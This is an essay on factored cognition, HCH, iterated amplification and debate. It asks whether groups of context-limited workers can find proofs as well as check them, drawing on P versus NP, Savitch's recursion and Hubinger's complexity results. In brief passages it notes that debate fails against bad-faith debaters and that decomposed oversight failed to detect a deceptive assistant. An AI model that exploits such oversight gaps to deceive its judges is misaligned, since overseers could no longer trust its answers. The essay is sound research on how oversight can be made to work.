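# Finding proofs and checking proofs: a possible limit on factored cognition

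## What factored cognition claims, and why proofs are a test of it

Factored cognition is the conjecture that people or machines can solve hard problems by splitting them into small, mostly independent tasks, where the worker on each task knows little about the rest. AI safety researchers took it up because training a machine requires someone to judge whether its answers are good, and nobody can do that for a hard enough question. If people could judge every small piece of the work behind an answer, those judgments might provide the missing training signal.

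Checking a written proof seems to fit the conjecture, because a reader can work line by line, and it makes little difference if a different reader checks each line. It is much less clear that a group of people who each saw only one line could have found the proof.

### The main ideas

*Factored Cognition*, by Ought, a non-profit that ran experiments on the idea, describes a thought experiment that starts with the questions a person can answer in 15 minutes at a computer. These include many that require fact-finding or calculation, but probably not one about spontaneously broken supersymmetry if the person has never heard of the field. In what Ought calls a one-step amplification, the person gets 100 assistants, each a very fast copy of that person with 15 minutes of its own. If each assistant also gets 100 assistants, about 2,500 hours of work go into a single answer, though no one works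 for more than 15 minutes.

The 15 minutes are an example of a context limit, a bound on how much one worker may read, remember and do before answering. Without a limit the conjecture would be trivial, since one worker with enough time and reading material could do the whole problem and call it a single task. The limit can also apply to reading. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) imagine asking what the largest risks are in carrying out a hundred-page design document. A worker who may look at only small parts of the document has to ask others about the rest.

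If the delegation goes on without end, the result is HCH, short for "Humans consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018; first published in 2016) describes a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine, so Hugh consults a copy of himself, who consults another, and so on. In a comment on the post, Vaniver gives a mathematical example. Hugh can't prove a conjecture, but he could if he had lemmas A, B and C, so he sends each lemma to a copy. The copy working on A wants three smaller lemmas and sends those to further copies. One of the smaller lemmas is easy, and the copy that receives it sends back a proof.

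Christiano was asked how much such a tree could do with ten levels, ten queries per person and one day each. He guessed that it could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass each other pointers to earlier work, but added that most people are less optimistic. His questioner replied that one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus.

That tree would need over a billion people, so the practical proposal is to approximate it by training a model. Amplification combines many calls to a weak question-answerer to answer questions it could not answer alone. Christiano and colleagues write the combination as Amplify^H(X), where X is the model and H is the person (in their experiments, a program) who chooses subquestions and assembles the replies. One of their tasks concerns a permutation σ, a fixed way of shuffling up to 64 items. To find where item x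 lands after 40 shuffles, H asks where x lands after 20, and then where the item in that position lands after 20 more. In symbols, σ^(2k)(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x)), with one extra shuffle when the number of shuffles is odd.

Distillation, the other half of the method, trains X on the answers of the slow combined system until X can give them quickly by itself. In the shuffling case, X learns to answer the 40-shuffle question directly, without asking anybody about 20 shuffles. The next round of amplification can then start from the improved X. Harth (2020), in *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*, illustrates the benefit with a person called Hannah, whose distilled model takes milliseconds to answer questions that would have taken her hours. She can therefore consult it as though it were a large staff.

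Debate has the same goal, but it uses two trained models that argue for and against an answer, and a limited judge who decides one small disputed claim. In an example from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the question is where to go on holiday. One model proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge then rules on the passport claim without having to compare the two destinations. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still treats debate as the prototype of what it calls amplified oversight, but warns that it fails if an honest debater can't efficiently counter arguments made in bad faith.

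### A proof in seven claims

Harth illustrates how well checking can split with an exercise from a linear algebra textbook. An operator T on R^7 is a linear map that takes each list of seven real numbers (a vector) to another such list, and I is the map that changes nothing. An operator is nilpotent if applying it some fixed number of times turns every vector into zero. The exercise is to prove that no T makes T² + T + I nilpotent. A slightly tidied version of Harth's solution runs:

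1. T has a real eigenvalue λ, which means that Tv = λv for some nonzero vector v.
2. Then (T² + T + I)v = (λ² + λ + 1)v.
3. λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾.
4. Call that number α. It is greater than zero.
5. So (T² + T + I)v = αv, which is not zero.
6. So (T² + T + I)^k v = α^k v for every k, and that is never zero either.
7. So T² + T + I is not nilpotent.

If two debaters disagree about claim 3, the judge has to expand a bracket, which is school algebra, and doesn't need to know what an eigenvalue is. Claim 1 follows from the theorem that every operator on a real space of odd dimension has an eigenvalue, which a judge can look up without understanding why it holds. By Harth's count, only claims 2 and 7 require anyone to explain a concept from the field.

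Some ways of dividing the proof into claims are better than others. One can combine claims 2 to 5 into a single claim, that some positive number α satisfies (T² + T + I)v = αv. If neither debater disputes it, the judge never hears how α was derived. The claims are still not fully separate, because they share symbols. Nobody can judge claim 6 without knowing what α and v stand for, but a debater can explain that in a sentence.

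A solver who doesn't have the proof must find its first line. The exercise doesn't mention eigenvalues, and the number it does mention, 7, matters only because it is odd (Harth points out that 1,439,995 would have worked as well) and could easily mislead. The solver has to see that nilpotence is a statement about every vector, so one well-chosen vector is enough to refute it, and that the odd dimension guarantees such a vector exists. A competent stranger can do the rest once somebody has asked "does T have a real eigenvalue?", but if the solver asks what "nilpotent" means, even a perfect answer leaves almost all of the work to be done.

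I wouldn't rest much on one exercise.

 

A student who has just read the chapter on eigenvalues will immediately try using them, and a large enough team could try every theorem in the book. But the exercise separates two things that "splitting a problem" can mean.

### Whether a good split exists, and who finds it

Harth turned the distinction into two hypotheses, which Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, restated compactly. In Shah's version, a list of statements is an explanation of a statement s if it includes the claim that the others jointly imply s. Each statement on the list may have an explanation of its own, so explanations nest into a tree. Idealised debate depends on the first hypothesis, that for every question there exists a tree for the correct answer in which the judge can verify every statement at the bottom. HCH depends on the second, that HCH returns the correct answer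 to every question. Shah argues that the first does not imply the second, because HCH must also find the explanations in the tree.

For some questions, such as multiplying 987 by 123, people break the problem up in much the same way whether they are working out the answer or explaining it. The difference is large for the theorem that there are infinitely many primes. The neat proof depends on asking "given any finite set of primes, can you construct a new one?", which few people who don't know the proof would think to ask. Harth compares the debater to a professor choosing the cleanest demonstration, and the HCH worker to a student who doesn't yet know the answer.

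A toy calculation makes the gap as wide as one likes. Suppose a statement has N possible explanations, only one of them simple enough to use, and a worker has time to examine 100 picked at random. The worker finds the good one with probability 100/N, which is 1% if N is 10,000. The judge's job, once somebody has presented the good explanation, is the same for every N. (Real workers don't pick at random, of course, and how much better they do is most of what is in dispute.)

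Harth gives this as a motivation for debate. Hannah may face a question that has a good decomposition she isn't clever enough to find. In a debate, she at most has to decide whether a decomposition offered to her is valid. Harth describes ideal debate as very nearly HCH plus a decomposition oracle, a hypothetical source that names the right subquestions at each step. For the exercise above, the oracle would supply the question about a real eigenvalue. In debate, the trained models take the oracle's role, which can require a lot of work. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) notes that the original scheme assumed an honest debater able to simulate an exponential number of steps, and offers protocols that need only a polynomial number.

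The early experiments on amplification had an oracle too. Christiano and colleagues call H a "decomposition oracle" because it was a hand-written algorithm that knew how to split each task. As a result, learning required relatively few decompositions. The shuffling task took about 7,000 calls to H, and across the five tasks the method needed tens of thousands of decompositions where ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples. Christiano and colleagues say clearly that these results don't show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks. They do argue that decomposing a task is strictly easier than solving it without X's help. This seems right, since someone who can solve a problem outright doesn't need subquestions. But the argument doesn't establish how much easier decomposing is, and in the eigenvalue exercise the difference is small.

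### The argument in premises

The case against amplification that proofs suggest goes like this:

1. Workers under a context limit can check a written proof between them.
2. Workers under the same limit cannot, in general, find the proof between them at an acceptable cost.
3. An amplification scheme has to find solutions as well as check them, and has only such workers to do it with.
4. So there are problems that one mind with enough time could solve and an amplification scheme could not.

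The evidence on premise 1 comes from complexity theory, software that checks formal proofs, and tests of people and trained models as checkers. The premise is about as safe as anything in this report for fully formal proofs, but less safe for proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long in which one debater claims that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and the judge must rule on a single inference about objects she has never heard of. They expect readers to be uneasy about this, and say that whether people can do it reliably is an empirical question. Outside mathematics, the premise can fail. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes an experiment in which delegating subtasks helped with factual and reading questions but failed completely at detecting deception, because the subtasks captured what a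 conversation was about but not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

Most of the disagreement is about premise 2, and much of it concerns the words "acceptable cost". Christiano and colleagues ask for little. The copies of X need not collaborate efficiently, and if ten of them do 10% better than one, training has something to learn from. Shah goes further and thinks of amplification as approximating a tree of perhaps 2^100 people, which perfect distillation would reach in about 99 rounds. He expects methods close to brute force to become feasible at that scale. Harth, who doubts the HCH version of the hypothesis, rules out brute force, arguing that a trained model can't emulate it. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* gives the example of perfect chess: an HCH tree could play it by searching every line of play, but a model distilled from the tree could not. Distillation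 can shortcut a huge tree only where some faster algorithm gives the same answers. The main question is therefore whether finding proofs is like shuffling, where such an algorithm exists, or like perfect chess.

Several kinds of evidence bear on that: theoretical results on the cost of search, mathematicians' accounts of how they found things, laboratory work on insight and expertise, classroom studies, the record of theorem-proving programs, and attempts to split problems among people or language models. They differ in what they can establish. A mathematician's report of sudden insight describes how one mind worked, whereas the premise covers every way of dividing the labour, including ways no human would choose. A program that finds proofs by splitting them is more direct evidence against the premise, provided that workers under the limit also chose the split. As of 2026, *Towards Human-AI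 Complementarity for AI Safety* still lists as an open question which tasks can be usefully decomposed.

Premise 3 is a claim about how the schemes are designed, so we can test it by looking at what they require. It holds for HCH by definition, but it doesn't obviously hold for training methods inspired by HCH, because they don't require the model that proposes an answer to work in pieces. Christiano and colleagues mention that the amplified system could define a reward which X then learns to maximise. If X, trained this way, can find answers without splitting up the work, and the workers under the limit only have to judge those answers, then the conclusion doesn't follow even if premises 1 and 2 are true.

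## P versus NP as a model of finding and checking

Complexity theory, the mathematical study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, has an exact version of the contrast between finding a proof and checking one. The problem is to decide, given a mathematical statement and a number n, whether the statement has a formal proof of at most n symbols. A formal proof is a list of lines in a fixed symbolic language, where each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules.

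The input gives n in unary, as a row of n strokes, which makes the input at least as long as the proof. This matters because theorists measure speed against the length of the input. In decimal, one million takes only seven digits, so even reading a million-symbol proof would count as slow.

Checking a proposed proof is fast. The proof has at most n lines, and if no rule uses more than two earlier lines, the checker has fewer than n² pairs to try for each line. That makes at most about n³ attempts, each involving only a few lines of symbols. Someone checking line 40 needs only that line, the rules and the lines it follows from.

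The obvious way to find a proof is to write out every string of up to n symbols and check each one. With an alphabet of 50 symbols and n = 100, there are about 10^170 strings.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some method can solve in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the input's length n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that some method can check within such a bound. The short-proof problem is in NP because the proof serves as the certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP, because the checker can solve the problem without using a certificate. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P.

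The short-proof problem is also NP-complete, which means that every problem in NP translates quickly into it, so a fast method for this one would give a fast method for all of them. This follows from the NP-completeness of satisfiability, which Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed in the early 1970s. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. For example, "(x or y) and (not-x or z) and (not-y or not-z)" is true when x and z are true and y is false. Any such formula translates quickly into the statement "there are truth values that make this formula true". If those values exist, the statement has a short proof, which lists them and works through the formula piece by piece. If they don't exist, the statement is false, and a sound system has no proof of it at any length. A fast way to tell whether short proofs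 exist would therefore solve satisfiability quickly, and with it every other problem in NP.

### Gödel's letter

The logician Kurt Gödel raised the short-proof problem in a letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, who was seriously ill at the time. Computational Complexity's *Kurt Gödel (1906-1978)* (2006) reprints the letter, which is dated 20 March 1956 and resurfaced only in 1988. Gödel considered a machine that decides whether a formula F of first-order logic has a proof of length n. He wrote Ψ(F, n) for the number of steps it takes, and defined

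φ(n) = max_F Ψ(F, n),

the number of steps for the worst formula. He asked how fast φ(n) grows. Gödel also claimed that it can't grow more slowly than n itself, which logicians later proved.

Suppose φ(n) were about n². A book-length proof has about a million symbols, so an ordinary computer could determine in 10^12 steps, which take minutes, whether a conjecture had a proof of that length. If φ(n) grows exponentially, no computer will ever do this for every formula. Urquhart, in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory*, notes that one can read the letter as the first formulation of P versus NP, about fifteen years before anyone defined NP.

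### Creativity and appreciation

Complexity theorists often describe P versus NP as a question about creativity. Aaronson's 2006 blog post *Reasons to believe* makes this one of ten arguments that P and NP differ. If they were equal, he writes, "creative leaps" would have no special value, everyone who could appreciate a symphony would be Mozart, and "everyone who could follow a step-by-step argument would be Gauss". A commenter doubted that a puzzle about networks was as rich as creativity in general. The reply was that it is as rich as any creative work whose results a computer can check quickly, though the claim about Mozart was harder to defend than the one about Gauss.

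Wigderson's *Knowledge, Creativity and P versus NP* (2009) starts from the claim that people who seriously study a question generally expect to recognise an answer efficiently once they have it. Fermat's Last Theorem took over three centuries to prove, but mathematicians needed only a couple of years to verify Andrew Wiles's 200-page proof. Wigderson guesses that a fully formal version might have run to 20,000 pages, and that a simple program could have checked it in a second.

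Fitting suitcases into the trunk of a car is NP-complete too. If someone had a fast general method for packing, they could turn Fermat's theorem into a set of suitcase dimensions, pack the trunk, and translate the arrangement back into a proof. Packing suitcases would then take as much creativity as number theory, which is hard to reconcile with what people usually mean by creativity. Wigderson takes the brain to be an efficient computing device, so any problem that a brain has solved was efficiently solvable by definition. He asks instead about "complete, universal creativity", the ability to solve every task whose solutions one can efficiently recognise.

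If P ≠ NP, there is no general and fast way to find proofs. No mathematician has ever had one, and Wiles found his proof without it. The model explains why finding can be harder than checking, but it doesn't explain much about how mathematicians find proofs.

### When a short proof exists but is hard to find

Some statements are hard to prove because they have no short proof. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, describe a result about Presburger arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin showed in 1974 that some true sentences of length n have no proof shorter than roughly 2^(2^(cn)), where c is a constant. Once cn reaches 10, that is about 10^308. Long proofs don't by themselves separate finding from checking, however, since nobody could read such a proof either. (Debate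 is partly an attempt to get around this, by having the judge read only the line in dispute.)

A cleaner test would ask whether we can find short proofs for statements that have them. Atserias and Müller (2019), in *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard*, did this for resolution, the proof system behind most modern programs for solving satisfiability problems. Resolution has one main rule, which cancels a variable between two clauses. For example, cancelling x between "x or y" and "not-x or y" gives "y". If "not-y" is also a clause, cancelling y leaves the empty clause, which can't be true. The three original clauses therefore contradict each other, and the derivation that shows this is called a refutation.

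Let r be the size of a contradictory formula and s the length of its shortest refutation. Resolution is "automatizable" if some algorithm always finds a refutation in time polynomial in r + s. The algorithm may therefore take longer when the shortest refutation is long. Atserias and Müller proved that even with this allowance, no such algorithm exists unless P = NP.

The proof translates any satisfiability problem F, with at most three variables per clause, into a new formula G(F) of size r. If F has a satisfying assignment, G(F) has a refutation of fewer than r^c lines. If it has none, every refutation of G(F) has more than 2^(r^(1/d)) lines. The proof works for c arbitrarily close to 1 and d arbitrarily close to 2. For r = 10,000, the limiting exponents would give about 10,000 lines if F is satisfiable and 10^30 if it is not. An algorithm that reliably found short refutations could therefore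 be used to decide whether F is satisfiable.

G(F) is built from the claim that F has a refutation of a certain length. If F has a satisfying assignment, that claim is false, and the assignment shows how to refute it. A prover who has the assignment goes through the supposed refutation line by line, which is routine work. The assignment makes something in each line true until the prover reaches the empty clause, which contains nothing that could be true. The assignment plays the same role as the question about a real eigenvalue did in Harth's exercise.

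Known algorithms are much faster than trying every possibility. Atserias and Müller cite one that finds refutations for formulas with n variables in time n^(O(√(n log s))), which is still far from polynomial. Resolution is also much weaker than the systems mathematicians reason in. For propositional systems closer to textbook logic, the negative results that Atserias and Müller review assume that certain cryptographic schemes are secure, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

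### Dean and Naibo's argument

Dean and Naibo, both philosophers, use results of this kind to argue that artificial intelligence won't make mathematical discovery much easier. They are updating an argument from the 1970s, and its premises are roughly these:

1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and its difficulty is accurately measured by the complexity of deciding which statements follow from accepted axioms.
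2. For a wide range of axioms and rules of inference, that decision problem has high complexity.
3. If a problem has high complexity, no machine that people can build and use will be able to decide arbitrary instances of it.

The second premise is the most secure. For axioms strong enough to cover ordinary mathematics, it is undecidable whether a statement has a proof of any length. A program that runs through all possible proofs will eventually find one if it exists, but no program can always tell when there is none. Presburger arithmetic is decidable, but there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for it needs more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some sentences of length n. Neither result depends on P ≠ NP.

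Most of the objections that Dean and Naibo answer concern the first premise. One is that mathematicians care about truth, and a statement can be true without being provable from a given set of axioms. They reply that deciding truth is typically even harder, so the objection doesn't help the optimist. Another is that mathematicians write informal proofs, which can be easier to find than formal ones. Dean and Naibo accept this, but think finding a convincing informal argument usually takes far more effort than formalising it afterwards. I find both replies reasonable.

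They also consider parallel computing. A machine with unlimited processors could efficiently solve many problems that an ordinary machine can't, but they cite arguments that such machines are physically impossible. This matters for HCH because its tree of copies is an unlimited supply of parallel workers, and it is why so much depends on whether distillation can find a shortcut.

Dean and Naibo take most seriously the objection that the general problem might be hard while the questions mathematicians care about are easier. For instance, there is a well-known shortcut for testing whether a number of the form 2^m − 1 is prime. They call for a theory of "natural case complexity", which would give more weight to the statements people are likely to ask about, and say they know of no systematic attempt to develop one.

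I think this concession weakens Dean and Naibo's argument more than they acknowledge. Their premises support the claim that no machine will decide every mathematical question, but they conclude that artificial intelligence won't substantially reduce the difficulty of finding proofs, which is a much stronger claim. The general problem was just as undecidable in 1600 as it is now, yet calculus has since turned many hard questions about areas into school exercises. Aaronson draws a more modest conclusion in *My responses to GASARCH’s P vs. NP poll*, where he calls it a common misunderstanding that P ≠ NP would stop computers from replacing mathematicians. In his view, it suggests only that machines which overtake people still won't have a general-purpose way to automate discovery. Dean and Naibo do add that the machine successes they examined in 2024 were forms of brute-force search, but newer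 systems could work differently.

### How well the model fits mathematics

Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP. The main reason to believe it is that thousands of people, as Wigderson points out, have worked unsuccessfully for decades on problems that all turned out to be equivalent. Even a proof that P = NP might change little in practice. Windows on Theory's *Reasons to care* (2013) discusses the possibility that satisfiability takes something like n^1000 steps, though it calls this extremely unlikely. That running time is polynomial, but an input of ten symbols would need 10^1000 steps.

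Even if P ≠ NP, finding proofs could be easy in practice. P ≠ NP rules out a method that stays fast as inputs grow without limit, but not one that works well on every proof short enough for people to care about. It also has no bearing on how hard a single theorem is to prove, because for any theorem with a proof, there is a fast program that just prints that proof. To describe the difficulty of Fermat's Last Theorem in these terms, one would have to treat it as a member of some family of problems, and there is no obviously correct family.

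Hardness in this sense also refers to the worst case. Gödel's φ(n) takes the maximum over all formulas of length n, so one very hard formula at each length is enough to make it large. P could differ from NP even if hard instances were so rare that nobody ran into them. Wigderson says suitcase packing may be like this, usually easy and only occasionally very hard.

Cryptography gives some reason to think the gap is more common than that. Anyone can multiply two secret 1,000-digit primes and publish the result. Checking the factors takes one multiplication, while finding them is, as far as anyone knows, infeasible on an ordinary computer. If so, hard instances are easy to produce. But whoever makes such a puzzle starts from the answer, which is not how mathematicians get their problems.

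Mathematicians mostly ask questions that arise within some explanatory framework, and Aaronson argues that this selects very strongly for questions they can answer. Gauss thought Fermat's Last Theorem was arbitrary, but in the 1980s mathematicians connected it to the theory of elliptic curves, and it was proved a decade later. Aaronson contrasts it with the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding one, you always reach 1. The conjecture has almost no visible connection to the rest of mathematics, and mathematicians have made little progress on it.

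Some of this is hindsight, since mathematicians often discover that a problem was well connected by solving it. But if Aaronson is even roughly right, worst-case theorems are a poor guide to how hard research problems are. How people find the connections matters more, and so does whether someone who sees only a small part of mathematics could find them.

If P ≠ NP, no method finds all short proofs quickly, whether it uses one mathematician or ten thousand, so this hardness is not an argument against factored cognition in particular. Arguing against amplification requires a problem that one mathematician can solve but a group dividing the work cannot. Proving P ≠ NP wouldn't show that such a problem exists, because the result would limit both equally.

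In one sense, any search that a computer can carry out can be split among people. Each step of a program involves only a few symbols, so people could take turns doing one step each without understanding the purpose, as long as they shared a notebook. If a computer can simulate a brain neuron by neuron, as Aaronson expects, then whatever Wiles did could be split this way too. But proponents of factored cognition want subquestions that a person can understand and judge. The basic version of HCH also has no shared notebook. A copy knows only what its question tells it, so anything it needs has to be included in the question or worked out again.

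## The cost of splitting a search among workers with little context

The missing notebook matters far more when a group is looking for a derivation than when it is checking one. We can use a small made-up example to count the work each task takes.

Suppose a state is a row of 20 bits, each a one or a zero, so there are 2^20 possible states, about a million. A fixed rule determines which states may follow which in one step, and anyone can check a step by looking at the states before and after it. The problem is to get from a state A to a state B in 16 steps. (Standing still counts as a step, so shorter derivations qualify too.)

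### Checking 16 steps and finding them

Once the derivation is written down, it is a list of 17 states. To check it, a worker looks up the middle state, M, then asks one copy of herself whether the first eight steps lead from A to M and another whether the last eight lead from M to B. Those copies split their own questions in the same way until each worker has a single step to check. This takes 16 workers to check the steps and 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 to split the questions, or 31 calls in all. No worker reads more than three states, or 60 bits, of the 340-bit list.

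If nobody has written the derivation down, there is no middle state to look up. The worker can still halve the problem, but she has to try every possible M, and for each one she asks the same two questions. Let N(t) be the number of single-step checks needed for a derivation of t steps. Then N(1) = 1 and

N(t) = 2 · 2^20 · N(t/2).

Four halvings bring 16 down to 1, and each multiplies the number of checks by 2^21, so N(16) = 2^84, or about 2·10^25. A computer making a billion checks a second would need about 600 million years. Workers can skip the second half when the first half fails, but if B can't be reached, they still must make at least 2^80 checks.

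Walter Savitch published this recursion in 1970 as a way to save memory. The workers can take turns, so the system only has to store one chain of them at a time, from the top of the tree to the bottom. The chain holds A, B, one midpoint for each of the four levels and a note of which half each worker is on, about 120 bits altogether. Savitch used the recursion to prove that if a machine can solve a problem by making lucky guesses, an ordinary machine can solve it with roughly the square of the memory. Allowing lucky guesses therefore adds no problems to PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory in any amount of time.

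A single searcher with a good memory would use a simpler method. She lists every state that one step can reach from A, then every new state that one step can reach from those, and so on. If B is not on the list after 16 rounds, it can't be reached in 16 steps. She explores each state at most once, so at most 2^20 in total, about a million, and her list takes up a few megabytes. The count of a million assumes that she can see which steps are available from each state. If she can only test pairs of states, she may need 2^40 tests, about a trillion, which is still far fewer than 2^84.

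### The size of the space and the lack of memory

The searcher's million comes from the size of the space, which is the same for the tree. Most of the tree's extra work is repetition. There are only 2^40 different checks of whether one step leads from one state to another, so a tree that makes 2^84 checks makes each one about 18 trillion times on average. If the workers could write their answers in a shared table, they would need to check each pair of states only once, but they would still make about 2^62 lookups. That is much more than the searcher's million because the workers also consider midpoints that nobody has reached from A.

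The tree's work grows much faster than the searcher's. If the derivation can have 32 steps instead of 16, the searcher still explores at most a million states, but the tree grows to 2^105 checks. If the derivation stays at 16 steps and each state has 24 bits instead of 20, the searcher explores up to 17 million states, while the tree makes 2^100 checks. That would use up the entire tree that Shah imagined amplification approximating.

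If each state has 2,000 bits, or about 250 characters of text, there are about 10^602 possible states. Neither the searcher nor the tree could get through them all, so memory no longer helps. A mathematician whose half-finished argument fills a paragraph doesn't go through every possible paragraph. The example therefore shows how much extra work forgetting causes in a space small enough to search exhaustively, but it doesn't explain how people search larger ones.

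Halving is also only one way to split the work. Suppose ten steps are available from every state. A worker could assign each of the ten next states to a copy and ask whether B is within 15 steps of it, and those copies could do the same. This method follows 10^16 routes, about two billion times fewer than the 2^84 checks that halving needs. That is still about a billion times more than the ten million steps the remembering searcher would examine, because many routes pass through the same state and each copy that arrives there starts again. Other methods may be faster, since nobody has proved that every method with so little memory must be slow.

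If somebody names the right midpoints, as a decomposition oracle would, the number of calls falls back to 31. The early problem-solving programs described later relied on the same reduction.

### Subquestions that are as hard as the original

Even when good subquestions are easy to name, they may not be any easier to answer. Satisfiability is the standard example. Take the formula from the previous section, "(x or y) and (not-x or z) and (not-y or not-z)", and suppose a group of workers can answer only yes-or-no questions about whether a formula can be made true. Someone who wants the actual values can get them like this:

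1. Can the formula be made true at all? Yes.
2. Can it be made true with x true? Yes, so keep x true.
3. Can it be made true with x and y both true? No, because z would have to be both true and false, so make y false.
4. Can it be made true with x true, y false and z true? Yes, and the search is over.

A formula with n variables takes n + 1 questions. Complexity theorists call this method a search-to-decision reduction, because it turns finding a solution into a series of decisions about whether one exists. For each question, a worker needs to know only the formula and the values chosen so far.

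But the questions aren't much easier than the problem they came from. With 300 variables, the original question concerns 2^300 possible assignments and the next one 2^299. Only the last few are easy. If the workers answer by trying every assignment, the whole series of questions can take about twice as much work as the original question alone.

The same trick works for Gödel's short-proof problem. A person can ask whether any proof of at most 100 symbols begins with a given symbol, try other symbols until the answer is "yes", and then move on to the next position. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, they could find the whole proof in fewer than 5,000 questions. They would need no mathematical insight to ask the questions, but answering any of the early ones would require knowing whether such a proof exists.

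Amplification needs someone to find subquestions that are easier than the original question. Christiano and colleagues argued that decomposing a task is easier than solving it. That is true of this search too, but the subtasks are still too hard for anyone to do. In Harth's eigenvalue exercise, by contrast, the key question was easy to answer but hard to think of.

### What an ideal tree could compute

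Theorists can ignore the extra work and ask what the tree could compute if it were as large as necessary. Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, did this for several proposals for training AI systems, including amplification. He treated the human as an algorithm that can solve any problem in P but nothing harder, and assumed that training can produce a model of unlimited power. The human can consult the model during training. A proposal "accesses" a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, the human has a strategy that makes every optimal model answer correctly. The human may be unable to check those answers, so trusting them requires knowing that the model is optimal.

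In what Hubinger calls weak HCH, the copies send each other ordinary text, and each copy can read and write only a polynomial amount of it. He proved that weak HCH accesses PSPACE. In his proof, the copies simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The copies share no memory, so each one receives the machine's current state and the contents of its tape, carries out one step, and passes the result to another copy as a new question. A problem in PSPACE needs only a polynomial amount of tape, so the whole tape fits into each message.

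In July 2020, Hubinger published a stronger result, that weak HCH accesses EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. A machine running for exponential time may fill far more tape than a message can hold, so the copies ask about one small piece of the computation at a time, such as which symbol is two places to the left of the machine's reading head at step 5,000. The answer depends on only a few facts about step 4,999, which other copies can find. Even an enormous step number has few enough digits to fit in a message.

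This keeps every message short but makes the tree much larger. To reconstruct 100 steps of the machine this way, the copies ask more than 2^100 questions, or about 10^30, but only about 10,000 of them are different. As in the 16-step example, the copies repeat questions because the tree has no memory of earlier answers. A worker with a notebook could write down the answers to the 10,000 different questions and finish in a day or two.

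Hubinger's results are lower bounds, so the tree might do more than he proved. They do rule out one simple argument against factored cognition, that short messages limit what a group can work out. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) removes a similar worry about language models. It studies models that can call themselves on subtasks, each with a separate context, and proves that any computable problem has a recursive decomposition in which each subtask needs exponentially less active context than a standard model would. A model can't match this by summarising a single long sequence of its own text.

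Yang and colleagues also tested the idea by fine-tuning a model to solve satisfiability problems recursively, and by training a small one from scratch on records of exact game-tree search in Go. Both did better on long problems while keeping their active contexts small. But an existing search program had generated the Go records, so the model learned a split that somebody else had already found. Also, even when each subtask needs only a small context, the number of subtasks can be huge, as in Savitch's recursion.

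A commenter on Hubinger's post raised the main objection to his approach. The commenter argued that nobody can build a physical machine that solves problems outside P, and that an optimal model for HCH would solve such problems, so nobody can build one. Existing safety arguments for these schemes are about the optimal model, so they don't establish that any real system is safe.

One critic pointed out that the argument assumes P does not contain PSPACE, which nobody has proved. Another objected to equating P with what people can do, since a person can solve a satisfiability problem with fewer than ten clauses but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, although multiplication is in P. The second critic compared the proofs to a proof that a learning algorithm would reach the best policy with unlimited data and computing power. Nobody will ever have those, but the proof is still a reason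 to trust the algorithm more than one that might fail even with unlimited resources.

Hubinger agreed that arguments about optimal models don't automatically apply to real ones. He thought this meant a scheme also needs guarantees that hold away from the optimum, not that the scheme was bad. That may be a fair defence of the schemes, but the gap between optimal and real models makes the complexity results weak evidence about whether people or models could divide a search in practice. A tree that needs 10^30 questions for 100 steps of computation doesn't help unless something can replace most of the tree.

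### Branches that need to know about each other

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the AI alignment research institute MIRI, criticised Christiano's approach (MIRI, 2018). He imagined a large group of people who work for one day each, and who know only arithmetic but could learn algebra by the end of that day. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that depends on calculus. He ruled out the answer that they could act out a Turing machine running an intelligent program that none of them understood.

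Hubinger's proofs have the copies do that, so they don't answer Yudkowsky. He was concerned about safety as well as ability, because even trustworthy people can't judge the purpose of the symbols they are moving. Christiano replied that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far thinking can be decomposed. He hoped they could settle this by finding simple tasks on which they expected different results and testing them.

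In the discussion that followed, one commenter suggested that how hard it is to split a search depends on how much the searcher has to remember. The simplex algorithm, a standard way of solving certain optimisation problems, is easy to split because a table of numbers contains everything needed for the next step. One worker can update the table and pass it to another who has no other context. Other searches have what the commenter called "wide" state, because the searcher uses her current position, the places she has already tried and her earlier judgments about where to go next.

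The commenter gave the example of a program searching through moves in a game. If the branches are independent, separate workers can explore them and report to whoever assigned the work. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, fits this description reasonably well, because its neural network learns between games and stays fixed while it searches. A better program might keep learning during a game, so that a failure in one branch changes how it explores another. The branches would then need what the commenter called horizontal links. The commenter suspected that creative problems in science are often like this, and that a scientist might spend a whole week absorbing what others had done and leave before adding anything.

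Christiano answered that horizontal links aren't strictly necessary. If a worker on one branch needs to know what happened on another, she can have copies rerun the whole other branch as a subquestion. This always gives the right answer if the workers behave the same way each time.

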